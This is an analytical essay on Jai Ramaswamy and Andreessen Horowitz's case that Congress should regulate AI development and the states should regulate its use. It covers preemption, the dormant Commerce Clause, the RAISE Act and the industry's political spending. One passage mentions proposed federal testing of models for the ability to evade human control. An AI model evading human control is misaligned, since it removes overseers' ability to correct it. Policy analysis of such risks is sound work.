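# Jai Ramaswamy on the respective roles of Congress and the states in AI regulation

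## Who wrote what, and the legal background

Jai Ramaswamy is chief legal and policy officer of Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm known as a16z. Since 2025 he has argued, mostly in posts written with Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, that Congress should write the rules on how companies design, train, test and release AI models (development regulation). He also argues that states should punish people and companies that use AI to do harm inside their borders, for instance through fraud or discrimination (use regulation).

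The position consists of two independent arguments. The policy argument is that a startup cannot build one model to the specifications of many different states. The legal argument is that the Constitution may already forbid some state AI laws, whether or not Congress acts.

According to a16z's biography, Ramaswamy spent more than a decade at the Justice Department, where he prosecuted white-collar crime in New York, worked in the computer crime section and later headed the Asset Forfeiture and Money Laundering Section. There he oversaw the cases against BNP Paribas and HSBC, brought partly under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run compliance programs and also forbids misconduct. The difference between those two kinds of duty matters a good deal in the AI argument. At a16z he oversees legal work, compliance and government affairs.

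### The texts

The argument took shape over fourteen months, and Ramaswamy did not sign all of it.

- **4 February 2025.** Perault, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), wrote alone and set out the division between Congress and the states, a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a competitive model.
- **14 March 2025.** Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025), took the division to the White House and boiled it down to a rule: "Regulate harms, not AI model development." Collin McCune is the firm's head of government affairs.
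- **2 September 2025.** Perault and Ramaswamy, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), added the constitutional argument, with bills and laws from California, New York and Colorado as their examples.
- **Autumn 2025.** a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* is a recorded conversation among Ramaswamy, Perault and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas. The three look back on that summer's events and on the September post, which gives the approximate date. Here Ramaswamy added a technical reason: nobody can afford to train the same model to several states' standards.
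- **17 December 2025.** a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* turned the position into a nine-point program for Congress. It has no byline.
- **14 April 2026.** Ramaswamy and Perault, in *The Evidence Gap* (2026), moved from doctrine to proof. They argued that judges who must weigh a state law's costs against its benefits rarely have the data, and they proposed ways to produce it.

The roadmap is the easiest of these documents to misattribute. a16z issued it in the firm's own name, but the firm's podcast listing names Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault as the speakers in a conversation released with it. Attribution matters less for Perault's solo post, because the September post, which Ramaswamy signed, restates its division of roles between Congress and the states almost unchanged.

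He has also made the case on podcasts. *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation*, the 3 March 2026 episode of the think tank CSIS's AI Policy Podcast, covered the firm's entry into politics and its position on state and federal rules. In January 2026 he discussed regulating AI's use rather than its development on a16z's podcast, and in March he discussed competition with China and cybersecurity there.

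### The firm's stake

a16z invests in companies that AI laws would regulate. The roadmap addresses this directly: the firm's funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it says it wants trustworthy products and durable markets more than quick valuations. That is a fair reason to believe a16z when it asks for action against fraud. It is a weaker reason to trust the firm on development regulation, because there the compliance costs land on its own portfolio companies at once, while much of any safety benefit goes to other people.

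The firm is also a large political donor. Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) The network said it would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and federal races, and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

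Election filings show that Leading the Future's main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, gave $12.5 million each, as did Brockman and his wife, so four people supplied nearly all of it. The committee passed $5 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. It received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios, in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), attributes that money to the firm and its founders, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) attributes it to the founders alone. Either way, about $50 million had come from a16z's side by the end of March.

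Larger figures in circulation measure other things. Latin Times, citing the New York Times, puts federal giving by the firm and its founders for the 2026 elections at more than $115 million, but that includes money spent on cryptocurrency policy. The $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, which has funded a group that wants tighter rules.

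Some of the spending relates directly to the laws that Ramaswamy criticizes. Sledge, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that Leading the Future and its rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing a single House candidate in New York, Alex Bores. As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill on the safety of advanced models and one of the main bills criticized in the September post.

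This complicates a16z's claim to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small developers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Brockman helps to run one of the largest AI developers, and in 2025 he gave Leading the Future as much as Andreessen or Horowitz did. Perault concedes in his first post that big platforms might also prefer to avoid a patchwork of differing state laws that apply to the same product at once, but he argues that they can afford one and startups cannot. That may well be true, but large and small companies are still asking Congress for the same thing.

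### The constitutional terms

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists. One of them, in the Commerce Clause, is the power to regulate commerce among the states. For example, Congress set up a national framework for telecommunications in the 1930s and revised it in 1996 for the internet, so a call from Ohio to Texas is not subject to a different telephone code in each state. The power is broad, but William Jay, an appellate lawyer whom Perault interviewed for a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, notes that the Supreme Court has again enforced some outer limits on it since the mid-1990s, and that some matters remain too local and uncommercial for Congress to regulate. Technology seldom falls outside this power, because nearly everything in it involves commerce.

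Unlike Congress, states do not need their powers listed, because they hold a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. The term has little to do with police officers. Frazier's examples of its use are setting speed limits and deciding who may hold a driver's license.

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, whatever powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. Jay explains that Congress can forbid states to pass certain kinds of laws, but in practice the amendment also keeps it from ordering them to pass laws or making their officials enforce federal rules. That is why a city may refuse to let its police enforce federal immigration law.

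Federal and state powers overlap. Both levels of government enforce their own criminal, antitrust, civil rights and consumer protection laws, as Perault's February post acknowledges, and state attorneys general have joined federal agencies in suing the largest technology companies. The Constitution also doesn't distinguish between making a product and using it. Ramaswamy and Perault draw that line themselves because they think it best fits federal and state powers and the way AI companies work, so it needs separate arguments to support it.

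Where federal and state law collide, federal law wins, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this displacement preemption. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers in the a16z interview, sorts it into three kinds:

- Express preemption, where Congress says outright that states may not pass certain laws.
- Conflict preemption, where nobody can obey both laws at once, or where the state law undermines what the federal law is for.
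- Field preemption, where federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave states no room.

A defamatory restaurant review is an example of preemption. The restaurant's owner can sue the reviewer under state law but generally cannot sue the website that carried the review, because Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Kedem notes that Section 230 displaces state law on injuries and contracts, though it is not itself a law about either. Congress could likewise displace the states' AI transparency laws without passing a federal one. It should make its intention plain, however, because courts start from the presumption that states may legislate for themselves.

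The September post relies on a different doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause. Preemption requires a federal statute or rule that displaces the state's law. The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state laws that judges have read into the Commerce Clause, and it applies even when Congress has not acted. A company that invokes it has to persuade a court that the state law unduly burdens trade between the states.

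### The moratorium of 2025

By Perault and Ramaswamy's count, states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024 and Congress enacted none. Perault's February post had already mentioned that a bipartisan House task force discussed a moratorium on state regulation for a fixed period, during which researchers could gather evidence on the costs and benefits of AI and of AI regulation.

A version of the idea reached the Senate that summer in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main package of domestic legislation. According to Farlow's *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing most AI-specific laws, at first for ten years and in a later draft for five. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Trump signed the act without it on July 4. Farlow thinks Congress clearly had the power to impose the moratorium. On that reading,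 the Senate's vote was a political choice and did not settle what states may do under the Constitution.

a16z had been on the losing side. "We supported the moratorium," Perault says in the conversation with Frazier, adding that he understood why the word would trouble state lawmakers, who had won office in order to legislate. Ramaswamy gives two reasons for the hostility. One is the name. Americans are used to preemption, he says, but a moratorium "seemed new and novel". The other is a misunderstanding, which he is careful not to call misinformation: the proposal left the states a role and would have halted only certain forms of state regulation. Frazier adds that critics saw a ban on state laws with nothing to replace it. At a congressional hearing months later, Frazier recalls, the committee's senior minority member still feared that supporters of the moratorium wanted to end ordinary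 negligence suits, which in Frazier's account was never on the table.

Ramaswamy is right that a moratorium on AI-specific statutes would have left fraud and negligence law in force. But the name and the misreadings do not explain all of the opposition. If Farlow's description is right, the measure did not distinguish between development and use. The September post cites a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals as an example of a state law that raises no constitutional concern. That proposal regulates use, but it is also AI-specific, so the moratorium would probably have frozen it if New York had enacted it. A state legislator who fully accepted a16z's division would therefore still have had a reason to oppose the bill that a16z supported.

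State opposition continued after the vote, though it was never unanimous, and Colorado's governor had spoken in favor of a moratorium. By December, nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against efforts to curtail state AI laws, The Daily Upside reported. The a16z roadmap, published that month, differs from the moratorium on the two points that had caused trouble. It proposes federal rules in place of the state laws it would override, and an express statement from Congress that states may still regulate the use of AI and hear injury claims.

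## Why Congress should govern development and states should govern use

In a16z's recorded conversation, Ramaswamy said that who regulates AI matters as much as how, because "the who determines the appropriate how". The roadmap leaves the use of AI to the states for this reason. In his account, states have traditionally punished the misuse of technologies, while the federal government has set national standards for the technologies themselves. Legislators should therefore ask whether a rule belongs to their level of government before asking whether it is a good rule.

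On this view, a state gains no authority when Congress fails to act. Perault says in the same conversation that congressional action or inaction "doesn't really change the remit of a state". Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, thinks states must act when Congress doesn't. Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, quotes him as saying that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

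The dispute would matter less if a16z wanted Congress to regulate development vigorously. But Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) describes Perault as wanting regulators to stay far away from model development, and the firm advised the White House to regulate harms instead. It is consistent to believe that only Congress should write development rules and that it should write few of them, but a16z is asking worried state lawmakers to leave development to a legislature that it advises to regulate lightly.

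History suggests that Congress would have to do more than that. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress divided authority over technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it seldom removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. They also read the Supreme Court as requiring a replacement that regulates the private companies involved. Kedem, the lawyer in a16z's interview on preemption, thinks Congress has more freedom.

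### Models cross state lines

The policy argument's first premise is that AI models have a national market. Perault imagines a messaging app that changes whenever its user crosses a state border. In the later conversation, he says AI development is even more entangled across states, because a developer may combine parts of an open-source model from one state with a model from another, and a deployer may offer the result in a third.

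Ramaswamy, a former historian of political thought, traces the point to the weak union that existed under the Articles of Confederation, before the Constitution. Some states blockaded others or restricted their trade, and he says they "could have gone to war with each other". Smaller states might also have drifted into Britain's commercial empire. The Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this.

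That is a good argument for federal power over AI, which few people dispute, but a weaker one for keeping the states out while Congress does nothing. The states of the 1780s obstructed one another's trade, whereas Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few recent AI bills explicitly discriminate against out-of-state companies.

Many products cross state lines under differing state rules, and Fu and Phillips-Robins find that such differences alone have seldom justified preemption. To justify it, economies of scale in the market must also outweigh the benefits of local choice. They think model development meets this condition, because a model costs a lot to build but little to serve to one more customer, and because one model can support many products. They don't think uses such as screening mortgage applications meet it. Their study, which found broad preemption unnecessary, draws a distinction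 close to Ramaswamy's.

They disagree with a16z about urgency. They cite a count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado placed heavy duties on developers. But the study appeared on 9 September 2025, and later that month California's governor signed a law requiring safety reports from developers of the most advanced models, as The Daily Upside noted.

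Frazier also argues from consent, since California's rules on models would affect all three people in the conversation, but only Ramaswamy can vote there. Congress can remedy that by overriding state law, and it has acted quickly before. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, President Obama signed a federal law overriding the requirement less than a month after it took effect. But Congress has to agree first, and Weinberg points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that it has never passed a general privacy law for the internet.

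### One model, fifty standards

Ramaswamy says the firm worries most about model-level rules. Training a model means passing vast amounts of data through it for months, at enormous cost. He doubts that even a large company could train one model to Kentucky's standards and another to California's, so a state that regulates training sets a national standard in practice.

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier contrasts AI development with pig farming under California's law on how farmers house pigs. A farmer can build separate pens for the California market, but building a second frontier model is a billion-dollar undertaking. Lawfare published the same argument, that training "is not a modular process".

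This is the best of the five premises, but it covers fewer laws than a16z suggests. A company does not have to train a separate model for each state to comply with a law that requires it to publish a safety policy, or to run tests and report the results. It can train and test one model and send much the same report to California and New York. Most of the state developer bills that Fu and Phillips-Robins examined dealt with transparency of this kind.

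Perault and Ramaswamy reply that a company cannot confine its compliance to one state, because a statement that covered only the risks in that state would probably break the law. They are probably right, but the company then has to write paperwork that covers the whole country, not build a second model. Their case is stronger when a law blocks the release of a model that fails a test. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in 2025, would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer that changed a model to satisfy New York would in practice have changed it for everyone.

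The history of car emissions rules only partly supports Frazier's comparison with cars. He says that letting California redesign every car's engine would cause "nationwide chaos", but California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Manufacturers asked for a national standard once New York, Pennsylvania and others considered their own limits. In 1967 Congress agreed to override state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry adapted to two standards, but not to more.

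Frazier acknowledges the emissions precedent but calls AI "distinct" because flawed state laws could delay access to an unusually beneficial technology. His point about pig pens is a better answer, because a carmaker can build two versions of an engine far more easily than a lab can train two frontier models. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also rejects comparisons with older technologies, arguing that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than they did. The speech argument has some force, but the commerce argument is hard to accept for cars.

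### The cost to Little Tech

The third premise is Perault's argument that large platforms can cope with a patchwork of state laws and startups cannot, because a startup has to pull engineers off its product to comply. As evidence, the September post cites a study of Europe's privacy law, after which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. But that law is a single regulation for the whole European Union. The study therefore suggests that heavy rules, including federal ones, hurt small companies more, but it doesn't show that differences between states' rules do.

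Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, objects that the most contested state laws, such as California's SB 53, apply only to a few very rich companies, for which compliance costs are "a rounding error". He says the broader laws mostly require transparency and consumer notices, and that he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. Many of these laws are too new for the lack of evidence to show much. Perault and Ramaswamy would point to open-source developers, who cannot control where other people deploy their models, but a law that covers only the most expensive models would not apply to most small developers.

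Perault's own example is a startup trying to work out how to offer one tool in California, a different one in New York and a third in Florida. But that startup may never train a model. Its trouble could come from fifty different laws on hiring software or companion chatbots, which regulate use and which a16z would leave in place. The burden on startups is therefore a reason to have uniform rules for both development and use, and it does little to justify drawing a line between them.

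### Harm comes from use

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody, but no law dictates how to build one. They want governments to treat AI the same way. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and if existing law has gaps, legislators can fill them. a16z's roadmap adds that enforcement agencies should look for those gaps and have the money and technical staff to bring cases.

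The comparison to computers is convenient because it leaves out technologies that the government regulates before they cause harm. Federal regulators evaluate drugs before companies can sell them, and they keep two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear plant. Punishment after the fact works tolerably well against fraud but badly against an attack that kills thousands of people, because no penalty undoes the harm and the culprit may be beyond the reach of prosecutors.

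a16z partly accepts this. The roadmap suggests that a federal office test for national security capabilities, including help with chemical or biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. Frazier cites the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason to give frontier models exclusively to the national government. Both proposals treat what a model can do as a public concern before anybody has misused it. That supports a federal role in development, but it sits badly with the slogan about regulating harms instead.

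### Competition with China

Ramaswamy calls AI a new "control layer" of computing, through which people will direct their machines in ordinary language. He says the countries whose companies supply that layer will gain influence, as the internet's builders did. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had already become one of the most popular for developers to build on, he notes. He finds it "hard to imagine" that American companies could compete if they had to follow fifty state laws on model development.

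The stakes may be as high as he says, but there is little evidence that state laws affect them. In his first post, Perault treats DeepSeek's success as proof that the danger had already arrived. But when DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, the only enacted state law with extensive duties for developers was Colorado's, which had not taken effect, so state regulation can hardly explain how DeepSeek caught up. A single national regulator does not guarantee speed either. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that critics blame both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation.

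### How the line moved

The proposed boundary between federal and state authority has shifted since Perault first drew it. In February 2025 he wanted Congress to govern the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. He also wanted it to take the lead on liability for content and intellectual property, with federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission leading enforcement. "Performance" could cover almost anything a chatbot tells a user, and therefore much of what the firm now calls use.

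The December roadmap's version leaves much more authority to the states. It mentions only "development" when it divides the roles, lists children's safety and mental health among the areas where states may enforce their own laws, and would leave injury suits, known as tort claims, to state courts.

The concession on tort claims also lets states regulate some development. An injured user can argue in a state court that a company designed its chatbot carelessly. If juries agree often enough, the company will change the model for the whole country. The roadmap tries to reduce this effect by asking judges in negligence cases to consider a defendant's good-faith safeguards, but it leaves the claims with the states.

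### Four cases

A chatbot that poses as a licensed professional is an easy case for state regulation because states license doctors and lawyers. Perault and Ramaswamy accept New York's proposal on such impersonation. A deployer can comply by changing how its product presents itself, without changing the underlying model. The roadmap would also require chatbots to tell minors that they are not licensed professionals.

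If an employer uses a biased hiring tool, the roadmap says civil rights law should apply, and a state may enforce its own. But Colorado's law and California's AB 1018 also put duties on the tool's developer, such as assessing the risk of discrimination in advance, and Perault and Ramaswamy object to those duties. Their approach leaves a gap. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that courts usually find discrimination only after it has happened, and that they hold the employer responsible far more readily than the software supplier, even though the supplier may be the only party able to discover the bias early.

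Under a16z's roadmap, only Congress could require developers to test a model before release. Giving Congress this power makes sense because the risks are national and federal agencies can recruit the specialists more easily than fifty states could. But the roadmap proposes only that a federal office do some testing. It does not include a requirement that developers test their models before release, and states would be unable to impose one even if Congress chose not to.

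A duty to build suicide safeguards into a chatbot for minors is the hardest case for this division, because it both regulates design and protects against harmful use. The roadmap supports such a duty in substance, calling for providers to have protocols for refusing to help users harm themselves and for referring them to prevention services. Frazier is warier of state action on AI companions, which he describes as tinkering with a developing technology, and would rather states made human therapists easier to reach.

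State officials are unlikely to give up this authority. Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that Utah Governor Spencer Cox, citing harm to minors, wants states to regulate aspects of both development and deployment. Thirty-six attorneys general cited risks to children and seniors in opposing a ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

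The effect on other states depends largely on how a company would comply. It could retrain the model to refuse, which would affect every user in the country. Or it could add a filter to the product that detects talk of self-harm and shows a crisis line, and turn it on in only one state. A law that requires the result but leaves the method open need not dictate how anyone trains a model. A more precise test than development versus use may be whether a company can obey the rule in one state without changing the model that people get elsewhere. This test fits Ramaswamy's argument about training costs better than his own distinction does. It would also let states keep many disclosure and testing duties that a16z wants to take from them.

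### The governors' version

In November 2026 a bipartisan council led by Governors Moore, Cox, Mike Braun of Indiana and Josh Stein of North Carolina proposed its own division in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026) summarizes the principles in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, the federal government would address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The principles also oppose rules that conflict, favor large companies or keep small ones out.

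Ramaswamy could agree with most of that. However, the governors want Congress to regulate the national risks of development, while a16z wants it to regulate development as a whole. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, which is considerably more regulation of development than the roadmap proposes. They urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to work with the states on national standards.

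## Whether the Constitution already limits state AI laws

Some state lawmakers have justified AI bills by pointing out that Congress has passed none. In their September 2025 post, Perault and Ramaswamy reply that federal inaction is no "blank check", and that states cannot take over a role that the Constitution gives to Congress alone. They are right that a state gains no power when Congress stays silent, but its police power already covers products that reach its residents. The dormant Commerce Clause removes only part of that power, so their argument depends on how much it removes.

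Judges have derived three limits from the clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favor its own. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gives the example of New Jersey, which closed its landfills to other states' garbage. A state also may not burden interstate commerce far more than it benefits its own residents, which courts assess through Pike balancing. And it may not control conduct wholly outside its borders, a principle called extraterritoriality. Few AI bills discriminate openly, so Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the burden and extraterritoriality principles.

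### Cantaloupes, trucks and pigs

Pike balancing takes its name from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them at its plant in Blythe, California, 31 miles away. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, which would have required building a $200,000 plant it did not need. Arizona wanted the high-quality cantaloupes to be identified as Arizona-grown. The Court called that interest "minimal at best" and ruled for the company. It held that judges should uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless the harm to trade between states is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's "putative" local benefits.

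The Court cared more about the kind of burden than about the $200,000. It had long distrusted laws that make a business do in one state what it can do more efficiently in another. It also distinguished Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation from an interest in safety, where local rules had a long history. A New York law that makes AI developers publish safety plans does not force them to move any work there, and the state defends it on grounds of safety.

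Courts sometimes disbelieve a state's safety claims. Iowa once banned the 65-foot trailers that were standard in neighboring states, so truckers had to drive around Iowa or reload onto smaller vehicles. According to Mezzina, the judges saw no evidence that these trailers were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed, and struck down the ban. He thinks courts look for red flags like these more than they weigh costs against benefits.

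The US Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder, though it is unclear by how much. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped stalls, wherever the pigs were raised. Producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%, mostly outside California, which imports almost all its pork. The Court ruled against the producers, but the justices disagreed about the reasons.

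| Question in Ross | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an almost automatic ban on state laws that control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Could a court weigh these costs against these benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

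Perault and Ramaswamy's account of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* does not match the opinions, which Barnett and Blackman (2023) reprint. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, though Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority did. The four dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim at all, but Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dissenters would have invalidated California's law.

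Perault and Ramaswamy are right that six justices wanted to keep Pike balancing, but they go too far in saying that the other three would have abolished it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of those three, wrote that a law still fails if its burden clearly exceeds its benefits. She objected to weighing Californians' moral views about pigs against financial costs.

They also quote the Court, which they say recently "emphasized" that the Constitution may restrict states even where Congress has not legislated. In the quoted passage, Justice Neil Gorsuch was recounting a nineteenth-century case, which he said had "hinted" at such restrictions while leaving states "substantial leeway". He later told the pork producers that they could ask Congress for a uniform national rule if they needed one.

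The correct count helps Ramaswamy more than the count in his own post. Five justices accepted that costs spread across a national market can amount to a substantial burden. Barrett might also be willing to weigh burdens against benefits in an AI case, since deaths and thefts are easier to compare with compliance costs than moral disgust is. But when the Supreme Court splits, lower courts have to work out which opinion controls rather than simply add up the votes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with the four justices who found no substantial burden but thought their view controlled, and Mezzina considers that at least arguable.

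### Drug prices in Minnesota

On extraterritoriality, Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which they say struck down Minnesota's price rules for certain insulin products. The opinion, an exhibit to the Association for Accessible Medicines' *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), concerns generic and off-patent drugs and does not contain the word "insulin". The court upheld a preliminary injunction after concluding that the drug makers would probably win. They later won in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, whose final judgment in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) forbids the state from enforcing the law against sales outside Minnesota.

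The law penalized manufacturers for excessive price increases on drugs that eventually reached a Minnesota consumer. The state conceded that the law let it penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a distributor in New Jersey. The Eighth Circuit concluded that this controlled prices in other states, which older Supreme Court cases forbid and Ross did not permit. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* calls the decision one of the first major appeals rulings on extraterritoriality since Ross. William Jay, who appears with Mezzina on a16z's panel, argued the case for the drug makers.

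The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, is in a position like the Colorado manufacturer's, because its liability depends on where other people take the product. Mezzina offers a distinction that would help such a developer. He says California may ban the sale of pork from mistreated pigs, but a law against mistreating any pig whose meat later reaches California, wherever the pig is raised, would face serious constitutional questions. A state law on how companies test their models is close to a rule about how pigs are treated. But the Minnesota ruling is about prices, and a judge would have to stretch it considerably to cover safety plans.

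### An open model from Washington State

Perault and Ramaswamy imagined a Washington State developer releasing an open model that someone else then offered in New York. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so the developer might be liable without doing business there. They feared that a New York plaintiff could use the 2025 bill's ban on unreasonably risky models to block the release.

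New York has since rewritten the Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version follows California's SB 53, which relies on published safety plans and incident reports and does not ban risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began registering developers in November.

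New York's RAISE Act probably wouldn't apply to a small developer at all. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and Davis Polk notes that large developers have the heaviest duties.

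Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about startups that have no general counsel, but such a company can hardly afford a training run of this size. The 2025 bill would have exempted it too. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original threshold as more than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models. RAISE could still hurt Little Tech indirectly if large developers stopped releasing the open models that startups build on. This is a much narrower claim than the post's claim that state proposals would bind every open-source developer.

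Suppose, then, that the Washington developer is a large one. Perault and Ramaswamy draw five factors from the cases:

- whether the law's costs to interstate commerce clearly exceed its local benefits
- whether those costs relate to conduct entirely outside the state
- whether the law does non-economic harm, for instance by making the product worse
- whether it interrupts the flow of commerce, as a rule about trucks can
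- whether a company can limit its costs by leaving the state, separating its production or raising its prices.

The developer has a weak case on costs against the final Act, because it can give New York much the same safety plan that it publishes for California. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that paperwork makes anybody safer, and they may be right. But they also say that RAISE contained no provision to strengthen protection against harmful AI, although they had just described its requirement that developers put safeguards in place. The Pike test weighs "putative" benefits, so a state need not prove that its law has worked. The test does favor the developer in one respect, because it counts local benefits and most of the people whom a safer model protects live outside New York.

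The developer has a stronger argument about the law's reach outside the state, because it trains and tests the model in Washington and its disclosures concern work done there. Jay adds that some of the state texts he examined barred a company from marketing a model anywhere until it had filed its papers. He thinks the burden may be small, but he objects to needing one state's permission to do business in the rest of the country. But every justice in Ross rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if it has effects in other states.

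The non-economic factor offers a developer doubtful support. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that assessing catastrophic risk could make AI less safe by drawing a small team away from routine problems, but a developer with $500 million in revenue is not a small team. In Ross, three justices refused to count non-economic harms separately, while the four dissenters would have counted harms that are hard to quantify. The flow of commerce offers even less support, because nothing in the final Act stops a model at the border as Iowa stopped trucks, though the release ban in the 2025 bill came closer to doing so.

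The developer's best argument is that it cannot leave a state's market. A pig farmer can stop selling to California, but the developer of an open model cannot keep it out of New York, and users can easily ignore a license that forbids its use there. Roberts distinguished ordinary cross-border effects from laws that require compliance "even by producers who do not wish to sell in the regulated market". The second category fits open-model developers better than pig farmers. The post also argues that developers cannot pass on their costs because leading models have free versions, but this point is weaker for a company with that much revenue.

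Some legal scholars think technology has made the doctrine more favorable to state regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* starts with a case in which a federal court struck down New York's limits on adult material online because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Websites can now do this. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law on age checks for pornography sites, which the essay interprets as recognizing that platforms can adapt to each state's rules. The Texas case concerned free speech, so it supports the argument only indirectly, but developers can adapt chatbots that run on their own servers to each state's rules.

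It does not hold for open models. Allon Kedem, another member of a16z's panel, says their developers may lose the ability to separate one state's users from another's. A court could answer that open release is a business choice, and four justices in Ross concluded that the clause does not protect a company's preferred method of operation. The final RAISE Act would probably survive a challenge from the Washington developer. The 2025 bill was more vulnerable because it could have stopped a release nationwide.

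### What the cost figures measure

California's AB 1018 would require developers to test whether their systems are likely to disadvantage particular groups, and to pay for outside audits. The California Senate shelved the bill in September 2025 without a final vote, so it was still a proposal when the 2026 session began. Colorado enacted similar duties in SB 205 in 2024. Perault and Ramaswamy object that neither text is limited to conduct or sales within the state, although Colorado's covers only developers and deployers that do business there. They infer that AB 1018 could bind a Washington developer with no connection to California. Kedem is less sure. He says courts often avoid a constitutional problem by reading a generally worded law as covering only products sold or used in the state.

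To show that AB 1018 would be expensive, the post cites a legislative estimate that local government agencies in California would face costs "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually". Pike balancing concerns the burden on interstate commerce, so costs to California's own public bodies are nearly irrelevant, and Californians can vote out the legislators who imposed them.

The profit figures from the study of European privacy law are not much more useful to a judge, because they do not measure what AB 1018 or RAISE would cost an AI developer in another state.

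### The evidence that judges lack

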